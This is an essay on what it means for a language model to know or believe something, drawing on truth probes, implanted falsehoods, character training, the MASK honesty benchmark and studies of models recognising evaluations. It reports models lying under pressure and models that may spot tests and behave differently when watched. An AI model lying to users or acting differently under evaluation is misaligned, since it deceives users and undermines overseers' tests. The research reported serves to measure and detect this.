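The model in the last row didn't play a historical character. Its shift figure covers claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover 13 kinds of false claim.

Training on 300 answers was enough to make the models identify themselves as the character 98% of the time, but it barely changed the truth signal, and the models seldom defended the character's false beliefs. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. More thorough character training had a much larger effect on behavior and some effect on the probe's score. The probe and the models' behavior also agreed to some extent on individual claims. The models defended a claim about 27% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% when it was one standard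 deviation below.

How often a model defends a claim is an imperfect measure of belief, because it also depends on how readily the model gives in. The model trained on harmful advice defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time, but it would be odd to conclude that it didn't believe the rest. Comparing claims within one model is more informative. Among statements their characters would have accepted, the models trained on 300 answers defended the true ones 64.9% of the time and the false ones 14.2% of the time.

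These results fit the idea that a language model is like an actor who can speak convincingly as Darwin without adopting Darwin's views about light. We can find out what a human actor believes by talking to him after the play, but it is less clear whether we can talk to a model out of character. Some researchers think that a model always selects a character to fit the text, and that the helpful assistant people usually talk to is one of these characters. If so, a probe trained on plain statements might detect the beliefs of the assistant, or of whatever author the model infers from a list of encyclopedia facts, and the model may have no beliefs apart from those of its characters.

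One reasonable policy is to attribute a belief to the model if the signal stays the same whichever character the model plays, and to the character if the signal changes with the role. By that rule, a model prompted to be Darwin doesn't believe in the aether. But the rule helps less with deeper training. Open Character Training also raised the rate at which the models denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points. At some point it becomes more natural to say that the model's beliefs have changed than that it is playing a part. According to the role-playing study, a paper by David Chalmers on what we talk to when we talk to a language model draws this distinction between playing a role and realizing it.

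### Reading whole attitudes

A truth probe tests for one kind of mental state, and a researcher has to supply the sentence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of reading off a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of all the system's important attitudes over time.

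To tell what a model believes, researchers need to know more than which concepts are active. Activations that contain *kill* and *humans* could represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the whole proposition, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or suppose that one has happened so it can work out what would follow. Slocum and colleagues found a similar ambiguity. One feature that helped separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge also responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some of the implanted claims more as suppositions than as beliefs.

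Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which are stored and can become active. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. He suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. Probes read activations, so they can find at most what the model is judging about the text it is processing. Most of what we ordinarily call a person's beliefs are stored, and researchers can use a probe to study a model's stored beliefs only by prompting the model and seeing what becomes active.

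Chalmers avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat might represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This makes the project easier to start, but even if it succeeded, the attitudes in the log might not be beliefs in the ordinary sense.

The project has a precedent in the philosophical problem of radical interpretation. David Lewis asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew only the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, but allowed the interpreter to use only behavior. On interpretationist views, Karl's beliefs are, roughly, the ones included in the best overall interpretation of him, and each belief need not correspond to a particular state inside him.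 Decision theorists also derive beliefs from choices. If Karl prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to one that pays a dollar if it snows, he considers rain more likely.

Dispositionalists about belief reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. A single direction in a model's activations might cause all these dispositions, or a thousand unrelated mechanisms might, and the model would have the belief in either case. Chalmers's distinction between stored and active beliefs doesn't commit him to dispositionalism.

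Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth, and that their uniformity standard goes against the spirit of such accounts. They look inside models for a practical reason. Offering a language model a dollar for a correct forecast is pointless, and in 2024 models produced little more than short texts, whereas researchers could inspect and edit every number they computed. The behavioral part of this argument is now weaker because models write software and play games for imaginary money, and tests like those of Slocum and colleagues look for a belief's effects across many such tasks.

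One model used the inverse cube law in its calculations but rejected the law when asked to find errors, and how we should describe it depends on which of these views we take. If a belief has to be a particular internal signal, there may be a definite answer to whether the model believes the law, though nobody has found it yet. Researchers would have to identify the signal and check whether the model used it in both tasks. A dispositionalist would say that the model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the law and lacks others, and that there need not be a yes-or-no answer for further measurements to find.

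## Whether the definitions require truth, and what follows for detecting lies

In the ordinary sense of "know", a model can't know that gravity follows an inverse cube law, because the law is false, though people can disagree about whether the model believes it. The technical definitions differ on whether knowledge requires truth, which we can see by applying each one to a false statement such as "Hamburg is the capital of Germany".

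| Definition | Where truth comes in | Can a false statement pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the right answer | The answer key | No, if the key is right |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | The answer key, which sorts the candidates into right and wrong | No, if the key is right |
| Supervised probe | The labels used in training and testing | Yes, once researchers apply the probe to new statements |
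| CCS | Nowhere in training | Yes |
| Criteria for latent knowledge (ELK) | The assumption that the withheld answer is right | No |
| L-knowledge | The requirement that the extracted answer be correct | No |
| The four standards for belief | The requirement that the signal be right about most settled statements | Yes, if such mistakes are rare |

The definitions that exclude false statements all rely on something outside the model, such as an answer key, so a definition based only on the model's activations can count a false statement as knowledge.

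For supervised probes, whether a claim of knowledge requires truth depends on whether it covers a set of statements or a single one. "The model knows which scientific statements are true" summarizes a probe's accuracy on labelled examples, so truth is part of the measurement. "The model knows this statement" rests on a single output, without a label. The LLaMA 30b probe that Levinstein and Herrmann trained classified 82.1% of scientific statements correctly, so anyone who treated each high output as knowledge would probably credit the model with knowing some falsehoods. CCS needs labels to settle whether a high output means "true" or "false", but this single decision covers a whole dataset and doesn't check any particular statement.

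### The argument from truth

These differences lead to a short argument:

1. If a model knows that p, then p is true.
2. A probe can find the same kind of internal state when p is false.
3. Therefore, being in that state is not enough for knowing that p.

Few philosophers reject the first premise. The second is an empirical claim with good support. For example, a truth probe classified most implanted falsehoods as true.

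The words "same kind" matter for mathematics. Because "37 + 15 = 52" could not have been false, a model can't be in the state it has for that statement while the statement is false. But it can be in a state of the same kind, with a high position along the truth direction, for the false statement "37 + 15 = 53".

A model in this state may still know p if p is true and the model meets any further conditions for knowledge. One reply to the argument is therefore that the state is belief, and whether it amounts to knowledge depends on the world. We usually think about people this way, and nobody expects a brain scan to show whether Hamburg is the capital of Germany. But this reply accepts the argument's conclusion, because it implies that a probe measures at most one ingredient of knowledge. To show that a model knows p, researchers also have to check that p is true.

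Williamson could accept all three steps of the argument, though his view may seem to threaten it more, because if knowing is itself a state of mind, a probe might be able to detect it. As his Lincoln example shows, he doesn't think states of mind are confined to the head, so he would reject the idea that a model's activations are the whole of its mental state. On his view, two models with identical activations could differ in what they know.

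Williamson's view does suggest another possible sign of knowledge, which is persistence. He argues that knowledge can explain behavior better than true belief does. A burglar may search a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had believed this only because someone told him, wrongly, that it was under the bed, he would probably have looked there and left. In a model, though, persistence may show only that a belief is well entrenched, whether true or false, since models trained on false documents also persist in the false claims and defend them when challenged.

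### A consistent false belief

Suppose a model says that cakes should bake at 450°F however we word the question, writes recipes that use this temperature, and rejects the correct figure of 350°F. The model doesn't know the right temperature if we judge it by an answer key. But a truth probe might classify "cakes should bake at 450°F" as true, and CCS might give the statement a high value and its negation a low one. A researcher who used either method as a definition of knowledge would then have to say the model knows that cakes should bake at 450°F.

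This would mislead readers in two ways. They might set their ovens to 450°F, since people who are told that somebody knows something can reasonably conclude that it is true. They might also misunderstand what has gone wrong with the model. If it knew the right temperature and gave another, researchers could try to make it report what it knows. But this model has no better answer to report, so they would need to correct its information. Even a perfect direct translator, the honest reporter in the vault example, would answer "450°F".

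### Labels that are wrong

A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the labels match the truth only if the labellers made no mistakes. The scientific facts in their data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is doubtful because people can also sense balance and temperature.

Labelling errors do the most damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose a set of 1,000 statements includes 30 popular misconceptions that the labellers share and mark as true. A probe that detected truth perfectly would match 970 of the labels, while one that detected what people commonly believe, an alternative that is already hard to rule out, would match all 1,000. Training would favor the second probe, and so would a test on new statements labelled by the same people. Random errors do less harm because nothing in the activations predicts them, so they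 don't make a probe for some other property fit the labels better.

Wrong labels also weaken the definitions that seemed to require truth, because those definitions strictly require only agreement with the answer key. If the key contains a misconception, a model that repeats it gets credit for knowledge, and a model that gives the right answer does not.

In ELK, systematic errors favor the human simulator, which copies them. Christiano and colleagues say that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, people can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, they may need to keep the rate near one in a billion. They suggest several ways to cope:

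- Penalize an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better.
- Train another AI to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, so that people can withhold judgement in doubtful cases.
- Look for the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulating people, then discard them or label them again with more care.

The AI critic seems most useful against a mistake that all the labellers share, because they might well repeat it if they relabelled the example.

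### "Knowing" about a test that isn't one

Researchers often say that a model "knows" when it is in a test. This matters for safety because a model might behave well in tests and differently in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

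These scores are far better than guessing, so "often know" may be fair. But a model that mistakes a real conversation for a test can't know it is being tested, however confident it is, because its belief is false.

Li and colleagues ran a similar exercise on 746 transcripts with 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The models sometimes disagreed. In one transcript, the user asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and mentioned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading as a sure sign of a test. GPT-5.4 wrongly judged the task to be practical, arguing that real work has review criteria too. The task came from a benchmark.

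The models also responded to things that have little to do with testing. Among real conversations with six models, every judge rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores.

False alarms are easiest to see in real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations from several kinds of test and from ordinary ChatGPT use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the test conversations as tests, but also 5.38% of the real ones.

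Because of that second figure, most of the conversations GPT-5.2 flags as tests would be real if tests were rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are tests. GPT-5.2 would correctly flag nearly all of the 1,000, but it would also flag about 5,300 of the 99,000 real conversations, so about 84% of the conversations it flagged would be real.

Williams and colleagues looked at some of the false alarms and found that many came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Homework questions only look like tests of the model, but if a user sets a riddle to see whether ChatGPT can solve it, "this is a test" is true in one sense, though not the one the researchers had in mind. It is therefore less clear that such cases should count as false alarms.

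Without prompting, GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about being in a safety test during real use. A monitor found explicit reasoning of this kind in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2–26.8% of conversations from safety tests.

This is usually called "evaluation awareness", and "aware" is factive too, since nobody can be aware of a test that isn't happening. Yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refers to a "normal level of evaluation awareness on deployment prompts", where deployment means real use. Taken literally, this would be awareness of something false, but in practice the phrase refers to how often the model says it is in a test.

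A scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also relies on what the model says. A model gets 10 out of 10 for being "aware that it is being evaluated" if it says so without a hint from the tester and explains how it knows. This does no harm inside a test, where the claim is true, but a mistaken model in real use could get the same score. In one passage, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the verb "suspect", which is more careful because a suspicion can be reasonable and still false. It says some high-stakes tasks are so unlike a model's normal work that the model could "reasonably suspect" a test.

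Even if we require only belief, it is hard to tell whether a model thought, while working, that it was being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that asking the model later doesn't show what it recognized at the time. Knowing that the prompt came from a test doesn't show this either, since the model may have treated the test as an ordinary request. They cite a comparison in which the two usual measures give opposite answers about which model "knows" more often that it is being tested. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate at which it mentioned being in a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

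To get a label for each conversation, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers. When the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the figure fell to 0.1%, although the questions still came from a test. The symbol therefore seems to follow what the model takes to be the case, even when someone has told it something false. We would expect this of a belief, but not of knowledge. (The model may also have simply learned to link the symbol to certain phrases in the system prompt.)

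Before this training, the model's reasoning treated 9.5% of a set of user chats as attempts to evaluate it. Whether those verdicts were right depends on exactly what the model believed. Most of the users presumably weren't testing anything, so "The person who wrote this is testing me" could be false. But "I am in a test" was true each time, because the researchers were replaying the chats as part of an experiment.

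Donnelly and colleagues tried three ways of predicting the symbol from the model's earlier activations, with inconclusive results. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and on one dataset none of them clearly beat chance.

### Lies and errors

A lie depends on what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that somebody accept it as true. An inaccuracy is a false belief. A model can therefore say something false without lying, and can perhaps lie while saying something true:

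| The model believes | It says | Is the statement true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F | 350°F | yes | no |
| 450°F | 450°F | no | no |
| 350°F | 450°F | no | yes |
| 450°F | 350°F | yes | yes, by this definition |

The last case has a parallel in Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. But the comrade has moved there, and the soldiers find him. Some philosophers say that the prisoner lied, while others say that he only tried to.

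A perfect detector of falsehood would flag the second and third rows of the table. It would label an honest model as lying and miss the model that said "350°F" in order to deceive. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes probes that classified statements as true or false. The researchers supplied those statements, so the model wasn't asserting them, and the false ones weren't lies.

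Tests of models' answers can also confuse accuracy with honesty. Ren and colleagues object that developers have presented scores on factual benchmarks as evidence of honesty. A model that learns more facts will score higher on such a benchmark even if it is just as willing to deceive as before.

MASK measures honesty and accuracy separately. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The model also answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two related questions. If these answers agree, they count as its belief. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief about the proposition and therefore cannot lie about it.

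Another language model then works out which value of the proposition each response asserts. The statement made under pressure is compared with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief is compared with the truth to measure accuracy. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
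| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how honest current models are. But the scores do show that honesty doesn't depend only on accuracy. GPT-4o and Grok 2 had fairly similar accuracy, yet Grok 2 lied much more often. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of the four but was honest no more often than Grok 2, because it usually either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

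Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score counts every response that isn't a lie as honest, which partly explains the second result, as it does Llama's low rate of lying. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also gave each model ten attempts and counted a single lie as failure. So the results don't show that larger models are more inclined to lie, though they give no sign that size makes models more honest.

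Two checks support the measurements. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of cases. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier response had been truthful, its answer matched their verdict 83.6% of the time.

MASK doesn't directly check for intention, because its scenarios are meant to supply it. That assumption is more convincing for some scenarios than others. In one type, the model has private information and gives the user a false account, which looks like an ordinary lie. In another, the model continues somebody's draft that already contains falsehoods. A speechwriter who does this for a politician helps to deceive the public, but it isn't obvious that the speechwriter has lied.

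The method also assumes that a model states its belief when nobody pressures it to lie. A model that kept up the same deception in every conversation would pass the consistency check, and MASK would record its lies as false beliefs honestly stated. Researchers hope that activations will help detect such lies, but they would need to find a signal that the model uses as a belief. A probe that only separates true statements from false ones may not find one.

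The honesty score has the advantage of needing no answer key. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the key for MASK, and a person searched for the answer when the two disagreed. If both models made the same error, it would enter the key and distort the accuracy scores. It would not affect the honesty scores, which only compare a model's statements under pressure with its statements otherwise.

### Facts that nobody can check

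Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of a statement that researchers can't label with confidence: "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." If a probe marks it as true and a researcher then says the model knows this, the researcher has taken a side in a dispute among economists, with only the probe's reading of the model's activations as evidence.

The probe's reading might be good evidence that unemployment will increase if the probe has been right about 95% of the statements that people could check. But statements that nobody can check may differ from the rest in ways that affect the probe, and nobody can test its accuracy on them. A researcher who says "the model knows that unemployment will increase" is therefore claiming more than they can establish. Saying that the model "knows whether unemployment will increase" leaves open which answer is right,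 but still implies that the model has the right one.

The criteria of Christiano and colleagues don't help here, because they apply only when we already know that the withheld answer is better. We can know this about an imaginary vault because the authors decide what happens to the diamond, but the owner of a real vault wouldn't know whether the criteria applied.

We don't need to know the truth to establish that a model is lying. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If a model believed that it was even and told us it was odd to mislead us, it would be lying. We would need evidence of what the model believed, and we couldn't get it by comparing a signal with the truth. But we could still check whether the signal was coherent, whether it had been accurate on settled questions, and whether changing it affected the model's behavior.

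## Whether the definitions require justification, and what follows for trust

Even when researchers can check that a model's answer is true, they may not know why the model gave it. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes an imaginary person who claims to know a lot of facts. When asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the person correctly says French. When asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, they say Italian. We would then doubt that they had known the first answer, since they could have guessed it from Jean, a typical French name.

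The smaller version of BERT gave these two answers. It also gave Albanian, Spanish and English as the native languages of three other French-speaking actors, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane.

### Right answers by shortcut

Poerner and colleagues removed two kinds of question from Petroni and colleagues' cloze test to find out how much BERT's score depended on names. They first dropped questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then prompted BERT for the languages, cities or countries in which a person's first name and surname are common, and dropped the question about that person if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either name.

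BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after both. The remaining questions don't seem to have been much harder in other ways, since a version of BERT that received a learned code for each person or thing, instead of the name, fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after the same removals.

The Volvo B58 question has the same weakness, since someone who had never heard of the bus could guess its maker from the name. Gekhman and colleagues chose topics with many possible answers, because guessing one of about 200 capitals is much easier than guessing somebody's spouse. They also removed questions that contained the full correct answer, but this one contains only "Volvo", and the answer is "Volvo Buses". The probe may have ranked "Volvo Buses" first because of the shared word.

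Such shortcuts also affected research on how models recall facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that researchers had often used to study recall and that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, and that the model was unlikely to have memorized 365 of the facts because so few people look them up.

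Researchers also asked models about people whose names they had made up. The models can't have memorized anything about these people, but GPT-2 XL still gave thousands of answers that were among its top three choices in at least five wordings of the question. Giving the same answer to many wordings therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a fact.

A correct guess from a name isn't always a Gettier case. Marais had a French name for much the same reason that he spoke French. But suppose an actor with English parents grows up in Rome as a native Italian speaker and later takes the stage name Marco Bellini because it looks good on a poster. A model with no information about him answers "Italian" because of the name. The answer is true, and the model may even be justified, since names are usually good evidence of a person's language. Still, this name has nothing to do with his native language,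 just as the coins in Jones's pocket had nothing to do with those in Smith's.

The model's answer would match the answer key however the question was worded. A truth probe might also classify "Marco Bellini's native language is Italian" as true, particularly if it detects how closely the terms are associated. Both definitions would then count the answer as knowledge.

### Reliability, and the choice of questions

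In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The view sets no exact threshold, but the proportion of true beliefs must be well above half. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification, despite some well-known problems. Reliabilism is the easiest theory to apply to a model, because researchers can measure how often a process gives true answers without settling whether the model understands anything.

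They first have to decide which answers come from the same process. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. We could say he used perception, or vision, or the visual recognition of maples in good light. Each process has a different rate of error, and it isn't obvious which one matters.

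Suppose a model guesses the native languages of 1,000 people from their names, and 900 of them have names that match their native language. The model is right about 90% of the whole group and 100% of the people whose names match, including Bellini. But reliability is supposed to require more than a correct answer, and counting only people whose names match just selects the cases where the model is right.

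The same problem arises for probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 for telling true answers from false ones about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The 400 test items cover only 78 facts, so unless the researchers split the data by fact, many of the tested facts may also have appeared in training. Even with such a split, the result would be little evidence of how well the probe works on harder questions.

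The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several replies to the generality problem. Jack Lyons argues that the relevant process is the one psychologists would identify, including the conditions that affect it, such as lighting and attention. Erik Olsson identifies the process by how people ordinarily describe it. For example, most people would say that Smith saw the tree, and few would mention that it was a maple or what the weather was like.

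Lyons's approach may work better for models than for people, because researchers can inspect and change every step of a model's computation. Saynova and colleagues found that exact recall depended heavily on components in the middle layers, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late layers at the last token. If these are different processes, researchers should measure their accuracy separately. A single score for all questions about people's native languages would credit guesses based on a person's name with the accuracy of recall.

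### If the fact had been different

On Robert Nozick's account, a person who knows p would not have believed p if p had been false. The model fails this test in Bellini's case. If he had grown up in Lisbon and chosen the same stage name, his native language would have been Portuguese, but the model would still have answered "Italian". A model that had learned the fact from accurate biographies would pass, because the biographies would have listed his native language as Portuguese.

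Researchers can't change where an actor grew up, but they could retrain a model on biographies in which he grew up in Lisbon. If the model then gave his native language as Portuguese, that would show that its answers depend on its training text. They would depend on the facts only if the biographies did too, and models trained on false documents show how easily answers can follow the text instead of the facts. A test that doesn't require retraining is to compare people who have similar names but different native languages.

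The test is no use for arithmetic, because a correct sum could not have been false. Nozick also required that the person would still believe p in slightly different circumstances in which p was true, and for arithmetic only this condition can distinguish knowledge from other true beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues' criteria for latent knowledge are close to Nozick's account, because both depend on what would have happened if the fact had been different. Nozick considers what the person would then have believed, whereas Christiano and colleagues keep the model's output the same and consider how well it would have scored.

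The difference matters in the Bellini example. A feature that responds to Italian-sounding names is correlated with speaking Italian, and it helps a model predict text about people. The output "Italian" also has a lower loss than it would if Bellini had grown up in Lisbon. The model therefore seems to meet the criteria for knowing his native language, unless a correlation that fails for stage names is too unreliable.

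Safety instead requires that the belief could not easily have been false. One way to test a model for this might be to make small changes to the question and count the errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* applied this test to truth probes by adding typos to statements, reordering words to sound like Yoda, and translating statements into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, and did worse as the altered statements became less like ordinary text. The paper trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't just a failure of probes trained on the original wording to transfer.

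A verdict that changes because of a typo isn't very safe, but surviving every typo may not make it safe either, because guessing from names can go wrong for people with other names. To test for this, we would have to vary the person as well as the wording, and count errors about those other people. Those errors are strictly different beliefs, but they count because the same method produced them.

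### Reasons and abilities

Many philosophers think that a person must have reasons for a belief to be justified in holding it. Fierro and colleagues suggest several candidates for a model's reasons, including its written reasoning, the sources it cites, and the training documents that most influenced its answer. They also mention a proposal to use a well-calibrated probability as the justification.

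A good reason doesn't justify a belief that doesn't depend on it. In an example of Goldman's, Arthur justifiedly believes two claims that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he wants it to be true, so that belief is not justified. Similarly, a model asked to explain its answer about Bellini might correctly write that he grew up in Rome. If Bellini's name produced the answer and the model added Rome afterwards, the explanation doesn't justify the answer. To test this, researchers could suppress the information about Rome and see whether the answer changed.

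Tracing an answer to a training document avoids this problem, because it looks for what actually influenced the answer. But the document may be unreliable. Sanford Goldberg argues that when we believe what someone tells us, our justification depends partly on how reliably that person formed the belief. If he is right and the same applies to models, a model that learned a fact from a careless writer isn't justified, even if it has stored the fact well.

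In virtue theories, knowledge depends on whether a person reached the truth through intellectual virtue. Linda Zagzebski describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but finds an innocent man guilty. Someone then secretly swaps the man with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge acted well, but the result was right only because of the swap.

Fierro and colleagues' virtue-based definition allows only truthfulness to motivate the model's belief, and nobody knows how to test that. Other virtue theorists require only a reliable ability, which is easier to study. Researchers could test whether a model got the answer right because it can recall such facts. Fierro and colleagues describe a partial test by Biran and colleagues, who left out facts that a model could predict without using essential parts of the question. This would detect a model that gives the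 same common answer for every person, but not one that guesses from a person's name, because the name is an essential part of the question.

### Reliable with no idea why

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, and none that he has one. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is not justified, though it came from a reliable process.

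In Keith Lehrer's case of Mr. Truetemp (1990), a surgeon secretly puts a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. According to Lehrer, he has the correct information but doesn't know the temperature.

A language model may be in much the same position when it recalls a fact. It often can't identify the document it learned the fact from, and it may recall the fact without any written reasoning. If BonJour and Lehrer are right, even answering every relevant question correctly would not show that the model knows the answers.

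One reliabilist reply comes from Goldman, who suggested that people keep something like mental lists of the processes they consider reliable and unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so we judge Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This explains our judgement without showing that it is correct. It also suggests that people who disagree about whether models have justified beliefs may have different lists.

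Lyons adds the condition that beliefs not based on inference must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. He thinks readers imagine that Norman got his clairvoyance recently, perhaps from radioactive waste. On this view, a model's recall may come closer to meeting the condition than Truetemp's device does, since that recall develops through training within the limits of the network's design. But a claim that an engineer writes directly into the weights looks more like the work of Lehrer's surgeon, even if it is true.

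Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses its justification because he should have been suspicious of it. Whether this works depends on what counts as a good reason for suspicion. The same question arises for a model trained on many articles about how often language models make things up.

Christiano and colleagues use a case like Truetemp's to explain what they want from an honest reporter. Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, but someone has replaced part of his brain with a tiny machine that produces the answer. It would be wrong to say that he gave this answer because he learned it in school. They care where the answer came from because something has gone wrong in Bob's head, and nobody could tell from the answer alone.

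### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Radford's examinee is almost the reverse of Norman, because he has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but has no confidence in his answer. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested a version of this case on people passing through a university campus. In their version, Kate has memorized the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603", which is correct.

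The researchers asked 30 people whether Kate knew the date and another 30 whether she believed it. Of the first group, 87% said she knew it, but 37% of the second group said she believed it. Across five such stories, participants attributed knowledge 77% of the time and belief 41% of the time. Many ordinary speakers seem willing to say that someone knows a thing without believing it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe it, in the sense that knowledge requires. The date is stored in her mind and guides what she writes. Panic only stops her from consciously endorsing it, much as packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. When they reworded the questions to make this sense of "believe" clear, most people's answers again fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

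Hidden knowledge in a model resembles Kate's, since the information seems to be there but something prevents its normal expression. However, Kate writes the correct date, while Gemma never named the right company in full. Kate will also probably remember the date once she calms down. A model is more like her if it gives the answer only after some reasoning or a different prompt, as many models do. If only a trained probe can find the answer, it is less clear that the information is available to the model in Rose and Schaffer's sense.

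Radford's reason for crediting his examinee with knowledge was "He remembers, so he knows," meaning that the examinee gives the right answers because he once learned them and retained them. This distinguishes Kate from a contestant who guesses "French" on hearing the name Jean, even if both feel equally unsure. It also suggests that the source of a model's answer may matter more than the model's confidence in it.

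### Telling recall from plausible error

If a model's activations showed whether it was recalling a fact or making a plausible mistake, researchers could use them as evidence of justification. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. They divided wrong answers into two kinds:

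- *Associated errors* depend strongly on what the model has linked with the subject. An example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama and Chicago often appear together.
- *Unassociated errors* depend little on the subject. For instance, a model with no information about a person called Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland.

(The paper contrasts the first error with the supposedly correct "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago". In fact he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so the association may have misled people too.)

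To classify an error, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

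They then tried to tell correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA:

| What the detector used | Against associated errors | Against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
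| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

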